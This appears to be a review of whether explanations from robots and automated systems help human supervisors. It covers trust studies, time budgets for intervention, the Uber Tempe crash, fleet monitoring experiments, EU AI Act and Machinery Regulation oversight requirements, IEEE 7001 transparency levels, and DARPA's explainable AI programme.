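Adapted explanations made people feel better about the robot but didn't help them save more survivors. The awareness test was too easy to reveal much, because someone who placed the robot at (15, 15) when it was at (30, 30) still got 6 points out of 10.

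The last row is the strangest, since people who trusted the robot more took less of its advice. (The medians in the thesis point the other way, but its statistical test is consistent with the averages.) Kap suggests that these leaders understood the robot better and so made more informed choices. That may be right, but the thesis does not report whether the advice they refused was bad, and there is no sign in the survivor numbers that refusing it helped.

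Such mismatches are common. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed experiments that measured both people's trust in automation and their reliance on it, and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". An earlier version of the review, in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), reports an average correlation of 0.15, with individual results from −0.23 to 0.71. At that average, differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in reliance (0.15 squared). The 0.71 result came from an experiment with just six people.

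People's reliance on a machine can differ from their trust in it. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a harder task can make people rely on a machine more because they need the help, while its more frequent errors make them trust it less. People can also change their behaviour without changing their opinion, as the army aviators seem to have done when they watched their imperfect software more closely without reporting significantly less trust.

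These correlations compare different people, and the link between trust and reliance may be stronger when one person's trust changes over time. Patton and Wickens found that both rose when experimenters made automation more reliable, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. A large increase in trust ratings may therefore come with a much smaller change in what people do.

Trust seems to be more closely related to how often people look at a machine. Patton reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, so people who trusted automation more tended to watch it less. The average comes from only two experiments, with 35 and six participants, but it fits the expectation in *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, that drivers who trust a car will monitor it less.

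Patton also questions whether researchers should treat trust calibration as the main goal. If trust hardly predicts reliance, correcting someone's trust in a robot may not correct how they use it. Trust still matters because people who have to depend on a machine they distrust may feel stressed and neglect other work to keep checking it. For oversight, though, researchers would learn more from measuring whether people rely on the robot in the right cases.

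### The case for acceptance

People can also die because they trust a robot too little. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, notes that a lack of trust can make people rely less on automation. A robot that guides people out of a burning building is useless if nobody follows it. Nayyar (2020) suggests that such a robot could persuade people to follow it by explaining itself, but that the explanations might also slow them down. Human emergency staff learn to avoid conversation during an evacuation for that reason.

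Distrust is especially wasteful when the machine is better at the task than the person. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from software that was right 95% of the time. Participants who trusted the software improved more than those who didn't, but both groups remained less accurate than the software alone. On average, they would have done better by accepting all its answers. In that situation, an explanation that only raised trust could improve accuracy.

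This is a good argument for making acceptance a goal in its own right, but a weaker one for giving workers reassuring explanations during the work, because accepting a robot and accepting each of its decisions are separate choices. Workers can agree to use a rover because it has a good record and spares them radiation, and still reject its next route. Webb and colleagues call trust that is good enough for the team to keep working "satisficing trust", and point out that aiming for this instead of fully restoring trust may avoid the risks of trusting too much.

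Makers can also seek workers' acceptance of a robot by giving them the same information that helps them calibrate their trust in it. If workers are told at the start that the rover is right only 60% of the time in dust, some may object to using it. Those who agree to use it will know when to check the camera on the wall.

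## Do explanations help a person step in on time?

Knowing when to doubt the rover is useful only if the supervisor can stop it before it does damage. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, read any explanation, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. If the supervisor is remote, receiving the picture and sending the command also take time. All this has to happen early enough for the machine to stop or turn before the accident.

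Reading an explanation uses up some of this time, though it may save some at the next step.

### A time budget for a car, a rover and a ship

The time a person has to step in varies widely across three hypothetical emergencies. In the first, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when someone steps into the road 80 metres ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking within 55 metres, or 2.75 seconds. In the second, a nuclear rover is moving at 1 metre per second towards a drum 30 metres away and needs 1 metre to stop, so its supervisor has 29 seconds. In the third, a cargo ship will hit a ferry in 11 minutes and has to start turning at least four minutes before that, so its supervisor has seven minutes (420 seconds).

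Each supervisor sees a 20-word explanation, which takes about five seconds to read. The times for the other steps are rough assumptions.

| Step | Car, driver inside | Rover, remote supervisor | Ship, supervisor on shore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.75 s | 5 s | 60 s |
| Read the explanation | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Understand | 0.5 s | 5 s | 60 s |
| Decide | 0.25 s | 3 s | 30 s |
| Act | 0.5 s | 1 s | 15 s |
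| Signal delay, both ways | None | 1 s | 2 s |
| Total | 7 s | 20 s | 172 s |
| Time available | 2.75 s | 29 s | 420 s |
| Time left over | −4.25 s | 9 s | 248 s |

The driver can't read the car's explanation and still brake in time. Braking without reading it leaves 0.75 seconds to spare, enough to read about three words. Any longer explanation of the car's behavior has to come before the emergency, in training, or after it. During the emergency, a display can usefully do no more than direct the driver's eyes to the road.

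The rover's supervisor has time to read an explanation, but a better design would stop the rover first and explain afterwards. A stationary rover is usually safe, so the supervisor could then take as long as necessary. Stopping first doesn't work for every machine. A car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash. A surgical robot that pauses halfway through a cut may harm the patient, so it should give its reasons before it starts cutting.

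On the ship, reading the explanation takes hardly any of the available time, and how quickly the supervisor notices the ferry matters far more. If they are busy with another vessel and take six minutes to notice it instead of one, the turn will come too late, however good the explanation is.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

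| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and still predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Predicts that the object is partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
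| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her movement. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to prevent sudden braking after false alarms. The system gave no warning during that second because Uber relied on the operator to see the danger.

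The operator's phone was streaming a television programme. The operator had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and had done so 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

An on-screen explanation could not have helped an operator who was looking at a phone, and it might not have helped an attentive one either. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, a faithful explanation would have reported that the object was not in the car's path. An engineer might have recognised the changing labels as a sign of trouble, but an operator looking at the road would not have needed them to see a person crossing it.

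The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians and would probably have prevented the collision. Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With no response from the driver, its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

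About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that alerts the driver after they look away for several seconds. This system helps a supervisor notice a problem, which has to happen before they can use any explanation.

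### Taking over from a car or a robot

People can lose track of the road even without a phone to distract them. Scimex's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers "out of the loop" and at risk* describes an experiment at Macquarie University in which people covered about 6 kilometres in a driving simulator. Those in automated mode rated their situation awareness higher than those who were driving did, but they recognised hazards less well and travelled further before reacting.

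Neither the CW-Net studies nor Tanevska and colleagues' study of pictured journeys measured whether explanations lead drivers to take over sooner. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, came closer to measuring intervention. They showed 33 people simulated transport missions in which a drone flew ahead of a ground robot. The robot sometimes asked the participant to take over in one condition and carried on by itself in the other. The drone's view either agreed with the robot's sensor data or conflicted with it.

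A conflict made participants more likely to take control but did not significantly slow their decisions, although an experiment this small could easily miss a short delay. The takeover requests made participants feel more responsible without significantly increasing their workload. The higher takeover rate alone doesn't show that people made better decisions, because taking over is an improvement only if the robot needed help.

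Like the side view that helped air traffic controllers, the drone's view gives the supervisor something to check the robot against, though it doesn't explain the robot's reasoning. The drone passes each place before the robot does, so what it saw may have changed by the time the robot arrives. Andersson and Othman recommend showing the time difference on the screen. Without it, a supervisor might stop the robot for a fallen log that someone has already cleared away.

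### Watching several cars at once

Companies that run driverless taxis may want one remote supervisor to watch several cars. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to monitor fleets of three, five, seven and nine simulated cars for 15 minutes each. Participants had to identify stuck cars and assign them to another operator. They saw video from each car, a timer showing how long it had been stationary, and a short message such as "Stopped In Congestion".

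Bogg and Birrell tested an alert meant to help people notice cars that needed assistance. A coloured border around each video turned amber when a car had been stationary for ten seconds, except during one long stop in each session. Participants intervened more often without the alert, both when the car needed help and when it didn't, although the researchers had expected them to miss more of the stuck cars.

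In signal detection terms, the alert seems to have changed people's threshold for acting rather than their ability to tell a stuck car from a waiting one. This may be because the instructions said amber meant the car had stopped but would probably move again soon, so the alert was partly a reassurance. When no alert appeared, the display didn't match the stationary car in the video, so it was reasonable to intervene in case there was a fault. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the stops without an alert always came at the end of a car's recording.

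The text messages had a stronger effect. When a message requested help, participants helped 92% of the time. When it didn't, they left the car alone 94% of the time. Following the messages is useful if the messages are right, but some of the stuck cars in the experiment stopped without a stated reason, and a supervisor who waits for a request may leave such a car blocking a junction.

Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a stop lasted (correlation 0.83). Just over half of all unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Participants couldn't see whether the passengers had finished, and some suggested a camera inside the car or further messages. One message at the start of a long stop was evidently not enough, because people began to doubt it as time passed.

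Bogg and Birrell recommend sending a message when a car is working as expected and none when it is unsure. This has the advantage that a failure of the message system would also prompt the supervisor to look. But a supervisor watching nine cars could easily overlook one that has stopped sending messages. The experiment recorded whether people intervened, not how many seconds they saved. In real service, the second operator would also need time to understand why the car had stopped, and an explanation could help then.

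### Under time pressure

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, the Western Australian researchers Tatasciore and Loft tested time pressure with their task of choosing uninhabited vehicles for missions. People had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the software's advice. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. Fuller explanations improved accuracy, so they can be worth having when time is short, but they did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

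Explanations sometimes speed up decisions. When Tatasciore and colleagues made students use the fuller display, the students decided faster but no more accurately. In an experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues, however, navigators took longer to understand a ship's plans when the display also showed the reasoning behind them. The results probably differ because the students' display did arithmetic for them, while the navigators had extra information to interpret.

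In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), fuller reasons improved accuracy only for people who were better at controlling their attention. A supervisor answering a radio call while an alarm sounds has less attention to spare, so they might also gain nothing. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment compared different people, not the same people when busy and when free.

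### Moral decisions in rescue teams

Rescue robots may have to put one person's life ahead of another's. Researchers who want people to remain responsible for such decisions use the term "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. One influential account requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people in charge, and that at least one person understand the system and its effects well enough to bear responsibility for them. Explanations could help someone gain that understanding.

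One way to save time is to settle moral questions before an emergency. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, 2021) compared three ways of dividing work between people and software, all with explanations. In a simulated medical triage task, experts could state their moral values in advance for the software to apply. They believed the software followed those values, but this did not make them feel in control.

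In *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, Zhang (2022) tested whether explanations could make people feel in control. Thirty-four people set the values that a simulated rescue robot would use to choose whom to save first, then watched it work. For half of them, the robot explained the consequences of their choices and what it would do in other circumstances.

| Average score | With explanations | Without explanations |
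|---|---|---|
| Questions about what would happen next | 40% correct | 26% correct |
| All situation awareness questions | 41% correct | 30% correct |
| Feeling of control, from 1 to 5 | 3.10 | 3.12 |

People who got explanations knew more than those who didn't, but felt no more in control. Zhang had made the robot faster after a trial run proved too easy, and some participants couldn't finish reading the explanations. Participants also couldn't override the robot once it had started. They were right not to feel in control, and an explanation that made them feel otherwise would have misled them.

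*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) describes a later experiment in which 72 people worked with two simulated firefighting robots. Each robot estimated the moral sensitivity of a decision from 0 to 6, using formulas based on a survey and advice from Rotterdam firefighters. One robot handed over decisions that scored above 3.5, and the other only those above 5.0. Participants could override the robot by taking any decision back or returning it to the robot.

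For sending firefighters in to rescue a badly injured victim, the formula was

*M* = 6.47 − 0.05*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*

Here *M* is the moral sensitivity and *R* is the number of minutes before the building might collapse. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit and 0 if it is above. *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise. With 40 minutes left, a temperature above the limit and a distant victim, *M* is 6.47 − 2 = 4.47. The first robot would let the person decide, while the second would decide by itself unless the person intervened.

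One group saw only the situation, the options, the estimated sensitivity and who would decide. Another also saw how much each factor contributed to the estimate. A third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. People who saw the consequences took back more decisions than the other groups. With the more autonomous robot, they did so more often as sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the other groups showed no such increase.

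This evidence about people's behavior suggests that the right explanation can prompt them to intervene in weightier cases, but explanations and interventions were only weakly associated overall. Verhagen and colleagues treated 4.2 as the point above which a person should decide, because survey respondents became uncomfortable with a robot deciding beyond it. On average, participants took back only 27% of the decisions that the more autonomous robot kept above that point. Only 53% of participants noticed any difference between the robots, although one handed over 71% of its decisions and the other 19%.

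The explanations did not significantly change the combined score for meaningful human control. That score was the lowest of five results. Two came from questionnaires about how much control and responsibility people felt, two from quizzes about the situation and the robot, and one from whether people intervened appropriately. Someone who intervened perfectly but felt rushed would therefore get a low score.

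Scores were higher with the less autonomous robot, 51% compared with 47%. Making more decisions may have kept people more involved. Similarly, Vogl and colleagues found that choosing when to hand over tasks helped pilots keep track of those tasks.

Verhagen and colleagues wrote the consequences by hand before the experiment, using their knowledge of the game. A robot in a real fire would have to predict them itself, and a wrong prediction could prompt a person to take over at the wrong moment. The experiment also can't show whether the extra interventions saved anyone, because most participants rescued every victim whichever explanation they saw.

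## What do laws and standards require, and do explanations help after an accident?

A law can require companies to make it possible for someone to oversee a robot, or it can require the robot to explain itself. European law mostly does the first, and much of it does not apply yet. A company could make oversight possible with a clear manual, a live camera picture and a working stop button, without telling the supervisor why the robot turned. If the law required only explanations, a company could comply with a robot that gives its reasons but has no stop button.

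### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Most of these requirements apply to the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, while others apply to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 13, reproduced on the legal website RGPD, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. Providers must also supply complete, correct and clear instructions. These must describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a system without such features can still comply. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, the aai-institute's guide for engineers, lists explanation techniques among the practices that can help a provider meet these requirements.

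*Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, covers human oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must enable the people who oversee a system to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

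Explanations could help with the first three, and Article 14 gives "interpretation tools" as an example. But providers can choose other means, so the article requires them to make oversight possible without imposing a general duty to explain. In *Legal Provocations for HCI*, Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022) similarly argued that the 2021 draft of the Act demanded much more of designers than making AI understandable to ordinary users.

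The article covers two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, knowledge and the power to act, but it does less to address boredom or bias. It requires only that supervisors can stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause this bias, and that a duty about awareness is hard to enforce. Awareness also may not be enough. When experimenters reminded people to check advice from software for uninhabited vehicles, their accuracy did not improve.

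### Which robots count as high-risk, and from when

The EU AI Act classifies the AI in a robot as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that certain EU safety laws cover and that an outside body must assess before sale, or if the AI is itself such a product. Software also counts as high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as recruitment or the safe management of road traffic.

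Articles 13 and 14 were originally due to apply to uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The two articles now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to products from 2 August 2028, so neither is binding as of December 2026.

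Through the Omnibus, the European Union also moved machinery into a group of products that already included aircraft, cars and marine equipment. Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to this group. Instead, the European Commission must reflect the articles' requirements in the rules for machinery, and take them into account when it writes new rules for the other products.

| AI system | Main EU law | Do Articles 13 and 14 apply directly? |
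|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | Medical devices | Yes, from 2 August 2028, if an outside body has to assess it |
| Industrial inspection rover | Machinery | No, but similar requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Self-driving car | Vehicle approval | No |
| Drone | Civil aviation | No |
| Ship's navigation equipment | Marine equipment | No |
| Safety software for managing road traffic | AI Act, Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |

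Of the robots in the table, only the surgical robot will fall directly under the two articles. The Act also exempts AI that is exclusively for military use.

If a manufacturer has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without complying as long as the design stays the same. Even a surgical robot that reaches the market in July 2028 could therefore remain exempt for as long as hospitals buy it. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

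According to the text on RGPD, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people an explicit right to an explanation when a decision seriously affects them and the deployer based it on a high-risk system from Annex III. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the people affected, not to the system's supervisors. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15* notes that the right excludes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car therefore could not use it to find out why the car failed to brake.

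### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), comes closer than any other law to requiring robots to explain themselves. It applies from January 2027 and covers many mobile industrial robots. It does not cover ships, aircraft or ordinary cars, and it exempts machinery for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety.

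One of its requirements covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine so that it tells operators its plans in terms they can understand, for example "what it is going to do and why".

This duty to explain is real but narrow. It covers planned actions, so it would not require an explanation of a detour the robot has already made. The explanation has to be comprehensible, but there is no mention of whether it must reflect the robot's actual reasons. The requirement also appears in a list of ergonomic principles whose stated purpose is to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. A manufacturer could reasonably conclude that a soothing explanation meets this purpose, although such an explanation might make errors harder to catch.

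The phrase "self-evolving" probably excludes a rover that follows handwritten plans, even though such a rover can give a faithful explanation from its record of beliefs and goals. The requirement does cover a robot that learns as it works, whose reasons would be much harder for engineers to establish. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a neural network that stopped learning before the robot went on sale.

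The rules on supervision are more demanding. Autonomous mobile machinery must, where relevant, have a "supervisory function" that sends information to a remote supervisor and accepts a few commands. This information must give the supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe position, and warn of dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. The machine must not be able to run when the function is off.

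Through this function, the supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state. A supervisor who saw a rover turn towards Waypoint C could stop it but could not use the function to send it back to Waypoint B. These rules would let the supervisor see the detour and end it, but would not require the rover to explain it.

The regulation requires an autonomous machine to perform its safety functions by itself, without depending on the supervisor's attention. The machine must also work inside a protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both. The regulation defines supervision as remote and "non permanent", and its rules for manufacturers include avoiding monitoring that demands lengthy concentration.

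Self-evolving machines must also record data on how their safety software makes decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data is kept for one year after collection. A separate log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. But both records exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the regulation's requirements. These provisions give accident investigators and injured workers no right to see the records, though a court might order access under other laws. The provisions also cover only safety functions, so a planner's decision to skip a waypoint might not appear in either record.

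By August 2028, the Commission must supplement these requirements with rules that reflect the AI Act's provisions on transparency, record-keeping and human oversight. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should not then need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The wording of those rules will determine whether the narrow duty to explain becomes broader.

### Aircraft, cars and ships

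Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts several kinds of aviation rules on AI safety components, but it can adapt them to aviation. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency separates explanations for people who use a system in operation from those for engineers and investigators. This is sensible because a pilot may have only seconds to absorb an explanation, while an investigator may have months.

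Britain's draft safety principles for self-driving cars leave out explainability, and its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks rather than to establish blame. The International Maritime Organization's code of May 2026 is voluntary, so it does not by itself require shipowners to provide explanations or a means of oversight.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels

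Engineers who want a more exact target can use IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering body IEEE. The draft version, described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), defines transparency as honest, relevant information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to the person receiving it.

The draft separates five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The scales are independent, so a robot can score well for investigators and badly for users. Below is a summary of the levels for users and accident investigators.

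| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | An interactive guide or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
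| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

To reach a higher level for investigators, a robot must meet every lower one. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a robot could answer why-questions without having a manual.

Winfield and colleagues scored RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras, motorised limbs and an internet connection. They assumed its makers had followed an ethical risk assessment and added a data recorder.

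| Group | RoboTED's level | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | Parents get a manual that covers risks such as addiction and over-trust, and families get an interactive guide |
| General public | 1 | The toy announces that it is a robot when it wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | It has a toy-safety certificate, and certifiers can see how its makers validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | It logs sensor inputs, commands and motor outputs |
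| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | They can see the ethical risk assessment |

RoboTED cannot explain its actions, but these scores may be adequate for a toy. Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing the levels through a risk assessment and giving reasons for leaving out higher ones. In their other example, a company planning a hospital vacuum cleaner decides against a why-function because lights and sounds can indicate the machine's few behaviours.

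The minimum for compliance is very low. A robot complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a good manual is enough. Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a robot "compliant" would be misleading, and say its makers should state its level for each group.

The nuclear rover that Luckcuck and colleagues designed could reach levels 3 and 4 for users, because its software would answer questions about past decisions and test hypothetical instructions. It would also store the reason for each change of plan, as level 4 for investigators requires. But level 3 for investigators requires a standard log format, and Winfield and colleagues noted that none yet existed for robots in general. Because the levels are cumulative, a rover that logged its reasons in its own format could score no higher than 2 for investigators, the same score as the teddy bear.

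A bigger weakness is that assessors check whether a function is present, not whether its answers are true. The definition of transparency excludes false information, but a robot with a "why?" button can appear to reach level 3 even if a language model makes up the answers. To detect this, an assessor would have to make the robot act for a known reason and check whether its explanation gives that reason. Winfield and colleagues also acknowledge that explanations can make people overconfident in a system.

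### What a recorder could show investigators

The levels for investigators build on the "ethical black box", a recorder that Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed for robots. They modelled it on the flight data recorder, which helps investigators learn from aircraft accidents. Winfield and colleagues consider such a recorder essential for autonomous systems. It would log what the robot sensed, what people told it to do, what it did and, ideally, what it decided and why.

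Suppose dust on the rover's lens makes it skip Waypoint B for a month, and a drum there leaks unnoticed. A recording of the rover's surroundings would show investigators that it turned away from an empty path. The command log would show that nobody ordered the turn, and the decision log would show that the planner changed the destination. Only the logged reason for that change, an obstacle between A and B, would point directly to a fault in perception rather than in the planner.

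Even without a logged reason, investigators could test whether the obstacle caused the decision by rerunning the software with and without it, if they had the original sensor data and the same software version. This takes longer than reading a logged reason, but it doesn't rely on that reason being correct. A recorder should therefore keep the raw data and the software version even if it also stores explanations. The people who drafted the IEEE standard also debated whether to require plain logs or explanations, because an explanation is the system's interpretation and can introduce errors.

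The investigation of the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe is strong evidence that records help. The NTSB reconstructed the software's mistakes from the Uber car's data, although the car had not explained anything to its operator. But investigators also had to learn why Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, and a robot cannot log the reasons for a company's design decisions. A single investigation can't show how much investigators would have missed with a simpler log, or whether stored explanations would have helped them further.

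### Responsibility and blame

Supporters of explanations argue that people can assign responsibility fairly only if they know what went wrong. In the leaking drum case, the rover's records might show that it never warned anyone about its dirty lens. Responsibility could then fall on the developers who provided no such warning, or on the managers who cancelled the cleaning. Without the records, the company could say that the supervisor should have noticed the missing readings. A recorded explanation can also protect the supervisor. If the screen gave a false reason for the detour, the records would show that the supervisor had acted on bad information.

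The main objection is that explanations can also make it easier to blame the supervisor. For example, the rover might display "Obstacle ahead, going to Waypoint C" for four seconds while its supervisor is dealing with an alarm on another rover. The company's log would show that the message appeared, and a lawyer could say that the supervisor knew about the detour and did nothing. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

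An accurate explanation doesn't remove this danger, because an operator can understand a problem and still be unable to act on it, like the shore operator whose radio link failed. An employer or a court might still blame that operator, particularly if the only surviving evidence is a message they received.

A detailed account of a company's design errors may have little effect on who is prosecuted after an accident, as the Tempe case shows. The NTSB's investigation found failings by both Uber and the operator, but Arizona prosecutors decided that there was no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

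Lawmakers can reduce the problem by deciding in advance who is responsible for what. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the person in the driving seat will generally be immune from prosecution for the way a car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. That protection doesn't depend on what the car's screen showed. The EU AI Act assigns duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, so a regulator can examine their conduct as well as the supervisor's.

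The objection is therefore a good reason to record more about the supervisor's situation while still recording the robot's reasons. The draft IEEE levels include the user's commands but do not mention what was on the user's screen. To judge a supervisor fairly, investigators also need to know when each message appeared, what else the supervisor was doing and whether a command could still have reached the robot in time.

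A driver with 2.75 seconds left to brake has no time to read a 20-word explanation. If the log recorded only the text, the driver would appear to have ignored a warning, whereas timestamps would also show that the explanation came too late to be useful.

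## How well do studies measure the goals that designers state?

A robot could reach a high level on the draft IEEE scale because it has a "why?" button, but only an experiment can show whether the button helps anyone oversee the robot. The military research agency DARPA paid for one of the largest sets of such experiments in its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help people understand, appropriately trust and manage AI.

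### What DARPA's programme tested

Eleven teams in the DARPA program developed explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, six of the eleven worked on autonomous systems, mostly in simulators and video games. The University of California, Berkeley, for example, used simulated driving and the strategy game *StarCraft II*, and the research company PARC used a simulated drone. Carnegie Mellon University's projects included mobile service robots and Atari games.

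Gunning's (2016) briefing for prospective teams, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, outlined the kind of task DARPA had in mind. An operator sends a simulated drone on a series of missions, reviews the software's explanations of its behaviour afterwards, and decides which future tasks to give it. Supervisors do have to make such decisions, but this operator makes them after the drone has landed. Making them well would not show that the operator could stop a drone that was about to hit a building.

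The briefing listed measures of satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust. It put identifying and correcting the system's errors under "extra credit", although both are central to oversight. Teams could still have measured them as part of task performance, and the measures of understanding included whether users could predict how to intervene.

Gunning and Aha describe four evaluation conditions: a system with explanations, the same system without them, the same system with partial explanations, and a conventional system that can't explain itself. No group received text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing useful.

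Turek, one of the programme's managers, reports in the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people took part in its studies. Of these, 10,800 worked through a study on their own, for example on a website that pays people for small tasks, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.

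Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. This is encouraging for oversight, but it conflicts with the Western Australian experiments, in which explanations mainly helped people accept correct advice. The programme covered many more kinds of task and explanation, which could account for the difference. Turek's slides give no figures for the finding, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

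### What the managers thought had worked

In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed the programme as it ended. They counted a varied collection of new techniques and a public software toolkit among its successes. They also found that training a system to explain itself could improve its accuracy, although they had expected explainability to reduce performance. The most effective teams combined computer scientists with experimental psychologists.

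The psychology team produced useful descriptions of how people explain things, but the planned computational model for predicting which explanations would work was "a bridge too far". DARPA had intended to test the teams' systems on common problems in the second phase, but the evaluators decided it would be more valuable to let teams explore different fields. They instead developed a scoring system for judging the design of each team's user studies.

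That decision probably produced a wider range of techniques, but it made their results much harder to compare. If one team's explanations help people play a strategy game and another's help people judge a drone's flight, the results don't show which explanations are better. Gunning and colleagues concluded that there was no universal solution and that researchers still needed well-established measures of whether an explanation is effective.

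### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most papers on explainable AI do not seem to report any test with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Of these, 253 had a title or abstract with a phrase such as "user evaluation", and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, described a study with people. The true share must be higher, because the search missed papers that described such studies in other words. Suh and colleagues point out that the share would be only 7% even if they had missed nine out of ten of these studies.

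Robotics researchers do better. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 62 papers from the previous decade. Of these, 59% included a user study, 9% tested the explanations only by computation, and 32% did not evaluate them. Many papers were purely conceptual, and the user studies mostly involved fairly simple scenarios. The review rated the results as good in only 12 papers. It also sorted the papers by motive, listing 22 under trust but only eight under control.

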